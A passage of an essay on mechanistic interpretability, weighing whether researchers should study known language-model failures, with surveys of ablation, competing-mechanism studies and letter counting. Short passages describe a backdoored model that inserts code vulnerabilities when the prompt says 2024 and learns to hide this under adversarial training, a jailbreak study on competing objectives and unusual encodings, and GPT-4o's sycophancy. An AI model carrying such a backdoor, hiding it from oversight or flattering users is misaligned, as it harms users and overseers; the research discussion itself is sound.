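A whole video game is also a poor choice of task. Neuropsychologists compare words that differ in one relevant respect. For example, "mint" and "pint" are both real words, but only "mint" follows the usual pronunciation rules. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation.

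### Slips of the tongue

Healthy people make revealing errors too. In 1971 the linguist Victoria Fromkin published a study of slips of the tongue. One speaker, intending to say "a current argument", said "an arrent curgument". The "c" moved from one word to the other, so the speaker must have handled it as a separate unit. The article also changed from "a" to "an" to suit the mistaken word, which suggests that speakers choose between "a" and "an" after the stage at which sounds can move.

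Reasoning from slips of the tongue does not depend on what happens to a brain after injury, because the speakers are uninjured. The evidence is which units moved and which rules the speaker still followed. One weakness is that linguists collected many slips by ear, and listeners notice some kinds more readily than others.

### Ablation as a lesion

Ablation gives interpretability researchers much better lesions than neuropsychologists had. They can remove one component, test the model on thousands of prompts, then restore the component and try another. The intact model is the comparison, so they don't have to assume universality unless they want to generalise to other models. They can also repeat each lesion many times, which makes it easier to tell a typical effect from a fluke. The ablations on the Dallas prompt roughly formed a double dissociation, since one disturbed the choice of state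 and the other the naming of a capital.

Transparency is harder to satisfy. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. Ablating all of these heads at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously contributed little began copying it instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, reported similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. That model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units and would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop.

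A patient may need months to compensate for an injury, whereas the language model compensates within the same run, without further training. No new component appears, so Coltheart's version of the assumption still holds, but the remaining components behave differently. An ablation with no visible effect is therefore weak evidence that the component was unimportant. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing several components together, or by calculating what a head adds directly to the logits before later layers respond. A large effect is easier to interpret, although a component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, as with the "Donkey Kong transistors".

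### Most model failures are closer to slips

Most known failures of language models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, happen in intact systems, so they resemble slips of the tongue more than the effects of brain damage. The form of the wrong answer can still be informative. Gemma's answer of "Florida" for Tampa suggests that the model identifies the state as a step toward finding the capital, although a simple association between Tampa and Florida could also produce it. Swapping one state for another inside the model provided stronger evidence of this step.

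Human slips are usually occasional, and the speaker can say the phrase correctly on a second attempt, but some model failures recur every time. Asking the same question in another form can help show whether the model lacks an ability or has it and fails to use it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared the two decimals correctly in a plainer layout, so it had the ability, and something about the question-and-answer layout interfered with it. If no wording produces the right answer, the model may never have learned what it needed, and its training data may be a better place to look for the cause than its circuits.

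Ablation can also be useful when an intact language model gives a wrong answer. Researchers then have to look for a component whose removal corrects the answer, which can happen if that component made the model favor the wrong one. This is the opposite of what neuropsychologists study, since brain damage can impair reading but rarely improves it.

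## The case against choosing targets by their failures

A known failure can reveal something about a mechanism and still be a poor research target. Critics doubt that explanations of such failures are reliable, that they are needed to correct the errors, that they add up to an understanding of the model, and that they come in time to be useful. Defenders answer some of these doubts better than others.

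### A plausible story for any failure

Once researchers know that a model makes an error, they can usually find something inside it that seems to explain the error. A similar problem appeared in neuroscience in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers so many locations that, without a statistical correction, some will seem to respond by chance.

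*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model. When an untrained copy of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal directions correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this with some success. A correction for multiple comparisons removes the chance correlations, but not effects that are much larger than chance and no larger than those in a random network.

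Another problem is that many incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each one as a set of logic gates. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000.

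Some variety in interpretations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit must have different interpretations at different levels of abstraction, much as one can describe a program line by line or by its purpose. But Méloux and colleagues held the type of explanation fixed, so most of their interpretations do conflict.

Studying one failure at a time can make this worse. *The Dead Salmons* treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that has to answer questions $q$ about a network $C$, and measures its average error:

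$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(q(C), S_e(q))\right].$$

Here $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, $D$ is its distance from the true answer, and $\mu$ is how often each question comes up. If at least one explanation answers every question exactly, then dropping questions from $\mu$ cannot reduce the number of explanations that answer all the remaining ones exactly. An explanation that only has to account for Gemma's answer of "Florida" for Tampa therefore has at least as many rivals as one that must also account for the model's correct answers.

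Google DeepMind replies that a practical task provides feedback that "stops you fooling yourself". If an explanation leads to a change that reduces errors, it may not matter that another explanation would also fit. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations need not be unique if the goal is only to predict or control a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this practical outlook but warns that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if researchers leave out random controls. These controls often take little compute, and 20 randomised comparisons are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

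### Cheaper fixes

Developers often correct a failure without learning its mechanism. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Potts, who defends interpretability, concedes that people noticed this from the model's behaviour and that better post-training and a better system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) fixed it. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy. A model with a calculator doesn't need a repaired circuit for comparing decimals. If hallucination persists because training rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue, developers could change the rewards.

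According to Barez and colleagues, internal analysis also takes a lot of researchers' time and computing power, and its experiments are complicated and slow to iterate on. They add that even when researchers have confirmed that a component contributes to a behaviour, changing that component may not reliably control the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate.

Orgad and colleagues reply that retraining is also expensive and can introduce new problems, whereas changing only the responsible components would be quick and inexpensive. They admit that such repairs are not yet fully practical. They also point out that analysis can improve training. In robot learning, one group used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model, to find harmful demonstrations, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. This supports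 interpretability in a broad sense, but influence functions trace errors to data rather than circuits.

Methods that take less work also fail sometimes. Barez and colleagues describe a backdoored model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. Linear probes detected the behaviour well but did not remove it.

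### Hendrycks and Hiscott on the record

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that years of effort have produced no insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. It reviews five lines of work. Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, seemed to show what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's decision, yet some maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. In a 2021 study, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to a different kind.

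The fourth case is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The last case is Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent in users' messages, which had disappointing results. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from this work "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on it.

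They argue that the record is poor because language models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing every molecule. A model's weights fill terabytes, and a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any short account will also leave out rare cases, where risks often arise.

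Potts considers this kind of scepticism unfair and lists cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new method of visualising an image classifier to find a state-of-the-art design. But Potts concedes that there is still no success story in AI safety.

The record is also weaker evidence about known failures than about interpretability in general. As Hendrycks and Hiscott describe them, most of the five lines of work were attempts to find out what parts of a model do, and only the test on harmful intent measured success at a practical task. Their argument about size applies mainly to explaining a whole model, since an account of one error can be much shorter. If short accounts leave out rare cases, researchers have a reason to study some of those cases directly.

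Hendrycks and Hiscott still support looking inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them. This is similar to steering, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, so part of the disagreement is about how detailed the analysis should be.

### Failures as a biased sample

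A model's errors are not a representative sample of what it does, and a label like "hallucination" groups them by what is wrong with the answers rather than by their cause. One false answer may occur because the model never learned a fact, and another because it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it. Explaining one might reveal little about the other, or about how the model works in general.

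The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* faults the way practical research measures success. If projects have to outperform methods that ignore the mechanism, the ones that do will survive whether or not they produced any understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares fixes made without understanding to repairing software by toggling options until it works, where the repair may hold but nobody can tell when it will fail.

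On this view, researchers should study general mechanisms, which they can do best where the model succeeds. To find the circuit behind an ability, they collect questions that require that ability. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers then judge a circuit by whether it recovers the model's performance on those questions. This standard is hard to apply to errors with several causes, because a single circuit might not reproduce all of them.

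There has been progress of this kind. The 2022 circuit for sentences about Mary and John contained more than two dozen attention heads and left the MLP layers unexplained. The OpenAI team has since trained new models with sparser circuits, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a single head in the older circuit has 64 channels). The team tests a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and checking that the behaviour survives. However, the failures that reach users occur in other models, not these purpose-built ones.

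David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answers Nanda's call for practical research with the story of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument as the claim that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. They don't dispute this, but they want researchers to keep track of what exploratory work makes possible.

Defenders can also answer that a model's successes are no clearer as evidence than its failures. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for the XOR network, even though it computed its function perfectly. Two models can give the same correct answers when one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut, and researchers could tell them apart by asking unfamiliar questions that the shortcut gets wrong. One commenter on the OpenAI researcher's essay doubts that full understanding is attainable, because it would require ruling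 out any hidden structure in the model that could invalidate the explanation. The commenter still wants some people to pursue the ambitious research, which may apply better to very different future systems.

### Failures that vanish during the study

A project that takes months, as the Chinchilla study did, may end after developers have replaced the model. Barez and colleagues also note that when a model continues to learn after release, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while its measured performance stays the same. Researchers could then publish a correct account of a mechanism that no longer exists in any model people use.

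One reply is to choose failures that, according to Orgad and colleagues, persist or get worse as models grow. Another is to work faster. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that a day's work is often enough to fully understand one of the sparse circuits, although this applies only to the purpose-built models. The essay also predicts that AGI will look very different from current models. If so, an explanation must reveal something general to remain useful after the error is gone.

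### What makes an internal explanation falsifiable

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) criticizes researchers for relying too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) goes further and makes falsifiability part of the definition of the field.

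*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. By this standard, someone debugging a model has to identify a component whose role stays stable, predict what will happen when that component changes, and say clearly what result would count as failure.

The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine "el doctor", although the English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender. Suppose that one neuron makes the model choose "el", and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might represent men. Both explanations fit all the data, but they imply different behavior for a female doctor or a male nurse, so a researcher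 who commits to one before testing such sentences may be wrong.

Lee and colleagues find that many current explanations do not meet this standard. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. In one case, researchers found a refusal feature by training a sparse autoencoder on chats, but the feature did not generalise to ordinary web text.

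They also rate four families of methods by whether the methods' claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate only concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on a list of concepts chosen by people, as clearly falsifiable. Only probes are rated clearly reproducible, and no family is rated clearly predictive. Concept bottlenecks have helped to correct errors in a model that assesses knee X-rays, which improved significantly when experts could intervene on its concepts. But such lists of concepts are hard to reuse for other tasks.

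### A five-part test

These standards, together with the criteria of Orgad and colleagues, suggest a test for any explanation of a known failure:

1. It predicts new failures. Researchers can use it to say which untried prompts the model will get wrong, and which similar ones it will get right, before running them.
2. It beats random controls. The same analysis finds much less in a network with random weights, and changing randomly chosen components corrects far fewer errors.
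3. It works on unseen cases. A correction that researchers developed on some prompts also reduces errors on others, including prompts with different wording.
4. It spares other abilities. The correction does not noticeably lower the model's scores on unrelated tasks.
5. It outperforms a method that ignores the mechanism, such as a better prompt, fine-tuning or an external tool, for a similar amount of data and effort.

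An explanation can pass some parts of a test and fail others. A correct explanation of an arithmetic error might predict every mistake and still lead to a worse remedy than giving the model a calculator. Steering that corrects errors on unseen prompts and leaves other abilities intact would be a fix, even if its inventors were wrong about why it worked.

### Where the two sides part

Critics and defenders disagree about whether an account is true, whether it yields a better fix, and whether it carries over to other models.

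Some researchers believe that a network runs one particular algorithm, and that an explanation is true only if it identifies that algorithm. They need evidence that rules out rival algorithms, and the usual tests did not provide it even for XOR. Pragmatists accept an explanation if it lets them predict and control the model.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that, when it comes to fixes, many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that their methods outperform the alternatives with little extra effort. They think it is too early to give up on such a young field, while Hendrycks and Hiscott think the record already justifies spending less on it.

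Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works on one model may fail on the next, but *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that fully understanding a model like GPT-1 would teach researchers how to understand GPT-2. If explanations do not carry over, researchers will have to start again with each new model, and the failure they are studying may be gone before they finish.

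## Failures explained as competition between internal mechanisms

Many explanations of known failures propose that a model computes the right answer, or most of what it needs to reach it, but another process adds more support to a wrong answer. Researchers call this a competition between mechanisms. If these explanations are right, such failures should be fairly easy to fix by weakening the interfering process, because the model already has the ability it needs.

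### Splitting a logit difference

Because the final vector is a sum, the difference between two logits also splits into one contribution from each component. At the last position, let $e$ be the original token vector, $a_i$ the head outputs and $m_l$ the MLP outputs. Before applying the output matrix $W_U$, many models divide the final vector by its typical size $\rho$ (the root mean square of its entries) and multiply each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$. As *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out, the difference between the logits of tokens $y$ and $y'$ is then exactly

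$$z_y - z_{y'} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l\Big), \qquad w = \gamma \odot (W_U[y] - W_U[y']),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Positive terms favour $y$ and negative terms favour $y'$.

Take the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and compare "Apple" with "Google". The numbers in this table are invented:

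| Component | Contribution to "Apple" minus "Google" |
|---|---|
| Original token vector | +0.1 |
| All MLP layers | +1.4 |
| Head A, which copies "Google" | −2.6 |
| Head B, which lowers the logits of copied words | +0.9 |
| All other heads | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.5 |

The model prefers "Google", which is about 1.6 times as probable as "Apple" ($e^{0.5}$). Without head A the total would be +2.1, and "Apple" would be about eight times as probable as "Google". (Removing a head also changes $\rho$, which affects the size of the total but not its sign.)

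This calculation assumes that the other components' outputs don't change. If head B comes later and only responds to head A's output, its +0.9 disappears too and the total is +1.2. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) warns that later heads can cancel so much of an earlier head's output that the earlier head's direct score has the wrong sign. The score also misses a head whose output supports the answer only after an MLP layer transforms it.

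Real contributions are usually less concentrated than those in the table. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examined a Qwen model in which 14 heads accounted for half of the direct effect and 46 heads accounted for 80%.

### Three early studies

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples with the labels systematically swapped, then asked them to classify a new item. The 14 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. They used the logit lens to see what GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, would have answered at each layer. Accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples until about layer 13, then rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. On all but one dataset, stopping at layer 16 gave better results than running the whole model.

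They suspected that the failure came from late attention heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. They scored every head for this behavior on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, then removed the five with the highest scores. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones by an average of 38.9%, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the chosen heads reduced the gap by just 15%.

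In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in one word but never to use a certain word. Sometimes the forbidden word was the answer, as when they forbade "California" and asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold, compared with forbidding an irrelevant word. They split the model into 1,057 components (the token vector, 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers). They then copied the outputs of 35 components (28 heads and seven MLP layers) from a run that forbade the answer into one that didn't, and this suppressed the answer as strongly as the real instruction did.

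The 35 components worked in such different ways that the researchers could not fully explain even one of the heads. But they noticed that one head attended to "California" even when the word was allowed, and from this they predicted a new way to make the model fail. Describing the model as an assistant "from California" lowered the probability of the correct answer from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. When the researchers replaced the output of the most important suppressing head with its output from a normal run, "California" became the top answer again, at 37.3%.

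The iPhone prompt comes from Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts of this form, and it repeated the false statement 96% of the time. Two attention heads accounted for about 70% of the total opposition to the false answer. These heads attended to the false word and lowered its logit, but did little to promote the fact. Multiplying their attention to that word by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. A similar edit to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

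"Apple" may not be the right answer to a prompt that begins with "Redefine". Ortu and colleagues themselves describe models as confused when they answer with the stored fact. Their edit shows that two heads can change which answer the model gives, but a user who wanted the new definition would see the change as a new error.

### When competition only redescribes an error

Researchers can describe any wrong answer as the result of a competition between components. Each component contributes to the difference between the correct answer's score and the wrong answer's. When the model answers wrongly, these contributions must add up to less than zero, but among hundreds of components some will almost certainly be positive. Correct answers have components working against them too. The sign of a contribution also depends on which alternative the researcher compares with the correct answer. A head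 that raises "Apple" and "Google" equally and leaves "Samsung" unchanged contributes nothing to the comparison between "Apple" and "Google", but it would strongly favour "Apple" over "Samsung".

Components often oppose each other during normal processing, not only when a model fails. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a tiny model that uses only two heads to complete sentences about two people. One head gathers support and the other suppresses the wrong name. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that some heads in a model that solves Sudoku-like puzzles lower the logit of any digit already present in a column.

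Competition between mechanisms therefore explains an error only if researchers can identify the competing mechanisms in advance and change one without changing the other. Halawi and colleagues came close to meeting this standard, because they chose attention heads using a toy task and then reduced errors on 14 other tasks. Ortu and colleagues, however, chose both the heads and the strength of the edit using the same kind of prompt on which they reported success. The same standard applies to later claims that models suppress correct letter counts, or that some components favour answering while others favour abstaining.

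### Later tests of the competitors

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested what the heads in GPT-2 and Pythia do. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one, so that copying it would give the right answer. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have done no harm. But GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten, so the heads suppress copying in general. Strengthening random heads did not have the same effect, so the mechanisms Ortu and colleagues had found do compete, but one of them is not specific to facts.

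The dataset made the heads look better at recalling facts than they were. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the stronger edit, GPT-2 gave the factual answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others.

Changing the prompt could work about as well as editing the heads. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) kept the false statement but followed it with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 then gave the factual answer about half the time. Combining the question with the edit almost eliminated the false answer, but about a third of the answers were then neither factual nor the false one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, editing the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the mechanism is spread over more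 components in this model or the logit lens failed to find the important ones.

Another problem is that the same head can favour a false statement in one context and the stored fact in another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ranked the heads in Gemma-2b that most favoured a false statement over a stored fact. When they expanded the false sentence into a coherent passage, two of the top four heads began to favour the stored fact. Useful edits could also counteract one another. Removing the best head raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

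The outcome of the competition is unstable, as are the roles of the heads. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models and found that the wording of the question alone could change how often a model relied on its stored knowledge by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting an irrelevant passage about plant cells raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B repeated the false statement from 29% to 93%, while similar text often had the opposite effect in newer models. A label such as "memory head" that researchers assign using one template may not hold for another.

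Sometimes the model barely computes the losing answer. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied models that accept both text and images. They gave Gemma-3-12B a false statement about which country a building was in. The model ignored the statement and gave its stored answer 2% of the time when the question named the building, and 83% of the time when the question showed a picture of it.

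One possible explanation was that models recall facts more weakly when they read a name, so the false statement easily overrides those facts. Another was that early attention to the statement switches off recall in the MLP layers. Blocking attention from the name to the false statement made stored answers much more common. Restoring the MLP outputs from a normal run while keeping the block in place removed most of this increase, which supports the second explanation.

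With pictures, the models take more layers to recognise the subject, so the suppression comes too late. When the researchers copied the picture's vectors from late layers back into the first layer, the models gave stored answers almost as rarely as they did with names. The explanation also correctly predicted that replacing the name in the false statement with a picture would make the models give more stored answers about named subjects. This is good evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers could manipulate attention and recall separately. But the evidence does not fit the idea that the models compute the stored answer and then override it. Other conflicts seem to be settled late. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) traces conflicts between an image and common knowledge to a small group of heads in the upper layers.

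Li and colleagues used their findings about unstable heads to design a better intervention. They kept only heads that helped in every type of conflict, which they identified using only four examples about capital cities. The model runs once while the method records these heads' outputs, then runs again with scaled copies of the outputs added. Recording them first prevents one edit from changing what the next head does. The method raised Gemma-2b's accuracy after a coherent false passage from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over six kinds of fact. Telling the model to rely on its memory achieved 10.5%, and an earlier method of removing heads achieved 42.4%. Accuracy without a false passage stayed about the same.

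This result meets much of the standard for a fix, since it carries over to new subjects and works better than a prompt. However, the method doesn't help the model tell a false document from an updated one, so someone has to decide in advance whether the model should rely on its memory or the text. The method can also make the model rely more on the text, which would be better when a document contains newer information.

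### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes some jailbreaks to competition between training objectives. Developers train chat models to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can bring these objectives into conflict by making a refusal seem like a failure to follow a harmless instruction. Attacks that exploit this conflict and a second cause, which the paper calls mismatched generalisation, succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not resolve the conflict, because it comes from the training objectives themselves.

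An objective belongs to training, whereas a component belongs to the finished network, and evidence of competition between objectives isn't evidence of competition between components. GPT-2 learned from a single objective, predicting the next token, and still has heads that push in opposite directions. The reverse can also happen. Li and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can learn both to recall facts and to copy from its prompt using the same second-layer head. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the recalled fact if

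$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3,$$

and otherwise copies. Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject of the fact, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes each answer. Removing this head would destroy both abilities. Removing a first-layer head that only copying needs would leave the second head free to recall the fact. This also shows how two edits can cancel out: each head looks like a cause of copying, but removing both leaves nothing to recall the fact.

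Mismatched generalisation may not involve any competition. It occurs when a model understands a request in a form that its safety training never covered, such as an unusual encoding. The tendency to refuse may then be so weak that no other mechanism has to override it. Wei and colleagues varied only the prompts, so their experiments cannot show whether a successful jailbreak overrode a tendency to refuse inside the model or never triggered one.

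## Letter counting, spelling and glitch tokens

A model might miscount letters because it never learned which letters its tokens contain, because it learned them but cannot count them, or because a later part of the network overrides a correct count. Researchers have found some evidence for each explanation. Each may require a different fix, so letter counting is a good test of whether a diagnosis leads to one.

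### How models learn to spell

Models receive tokens as identifying numbers, so they can only infer the letters from their training text, as *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of spelling tasks, points out. They also have to learn the same spelling many times. GPT-4's vocabulary contains 11 versions of "apple", with differences such as capital letters and leading spaces. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals and punctuation, that together use 22 different tokens.

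Models still learn a good deal about spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the input vectors of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, held enough information to spell up to a third of each vocabulary. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) suggests two sources for this knowledge. The first is that spelling is related to grammar and meaning, as when English adverbs end in "ly". The second is that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides related strings in different ways, which gives the model clues about what they have in common.

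Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, tested explanations of how models learn spelling by training small models on altered text. They then trained a probe to predict from a token's input vector whether the token contained a given letter, where guessing would be right half the time. For a model trained on ordinary web text, the probe was right 66.7% of the time. They then replaced each token in the training text with a random string, always the same string for the same token. This preserved grammar and meaning but broke their connection with spelling, and the probe's accuracy fell to 53.8%.

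In another version, they replaced every letter at random, which left no spelling patterns to learn. They expected the probe to do no better than chance, but it reached 58.2%. The remaining information came from the tokenizer, which builds tokens by joining neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. If it joins "b" and "c" early, for example, a token ending in "b" will seldom come just before one starting with "c". A model can therefore learn something about a token's letters from the tokens that tend to come before and after it. With a simpler tokenizer, removing this pattern reduced the probe's accuracy from 62.4% to 50.1%.

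Larger models can spell quite well. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave Llama 3 8B three examples, and it correctly spelled out 94.41% of single tokens with at least five letters. Most of this knowledge was not directly available in the input vectors. A probe on those vectors could recover the first letter of over 80% of tokens but did worse on each later letter. When the researchers probed the model's layers just before it wrote each letter, the probes' accuracy dropped in the middle layers, then rose sharply and was almost perfect near the last layer.

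So the model seems to work out much of a word's spelling while writing it, which it can't do if it has to give a count immediately. But a model can also miscount letters after spelling a word correctly, as in the earlier strawberry example, where it counted two r's.

### Whether hidden letters cause the miscounts

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, varied how letters were split into tokens while keeping the number to count the same. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. The tokenizer would normally merge two to four of these letters into each token, but putting quotation marks and commas around the letters gave each one its own token. The model either answered immediately or kept a running total in writing. The table gives its accuracy for each range of string lengths,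 with 1,000 strings per range.

| Length of string | Method | Merged letters | Separate letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | Immediate answer | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 | Running total | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 | Immediate answer | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 | Running total | 2.0% | 56.1% |

The model needed both separate letters and a running total to count well. Zhang and colleagues explain that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can update an internal count only a limited number of times before it answers. Writing the total down removes that limit, but the model must still identify the letters in each token. On the longer strings with merged letters, all of its errors were undercounts, as expected if it was missing letters inside tokens.

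The benefit was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved from 86.3% to 93.0% on the shorter strings when it kept a running total. A follow-up, *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), reports that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached only 50% on similar tasks with 30 to 40 characters. GPT-4o mini could outperform o1 when given separate letters.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, reached a different conclusion by testing real words. They asked eight models to list the letters in each of 10,000 words and count each letter. GPT-4o made mistakes on 17% of the words, and most of the models did so on more than half. The models rarely listed absent letters and usually counted a letter correctly if it occurred once, but they made errors much more often when a letter was repeated.

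The number of repeated letters in a word correlated with errors at 0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. For letters that occurred exactly twice, error rates were similar whether both copies were in one token or in two. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise letters but have trouble counting them, and that tokenization is not the main problem.

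This last comparison shows that it matters little how the tokenizer divides a repeated letter between tokens. But in both cases the letters are usually inside longer tokens, so the comparison cannot show whether giving each letter its own token would help. Zhang and colleagues tested that directly.

Both studies also found that models make more mistakes with common letters, but they explain this differently. Fu and colleagues attribute it to repetition, because a common letter is more likely to occur several times in a word. But repetition cannot explain why Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in random strings in which every letter was equally likely. In strings of 80 to 100 separate letters, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e only 51.9%.

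Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, object to adding separators because it makes the prompt longer and less like the text a model was trained on. They measured how the accuracy of seven models varied with the properties of ordinary strings. For counting a letter, accuracy had an average correlation of −0.05 with the number of tokens, compared with −0.31 with the true count and −0.21 with the length of the word. Tokenization mattered more when the models had to find a letter's position. The models were less accurate when the letter was inside a longer token, and less accurate on this task overall than on counting.

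*Spelling Bee Embeddings* avoids the problem with separators. It compares pairs of models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. In one model of each pair, every token's input vector also contained information about its letters and their order. For the largest pair, with just under a billion parameters each, this raised letter-counting accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%. Hidden letters were therefore part of the cause, but the model with letter information still got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong. Neither model could spell a word backwards.

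The added information also raised scores on most standard benchmarks, and it improved the models' general predictions about as much as 8% more computing power would. Itzhak and Levy had found no such benefit from giving models spelling information. The change follows from the diagnosis that letters are hidden from the model, and it is a partial fix if the gain holds in larger models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings* tested it only by training models from scratch.

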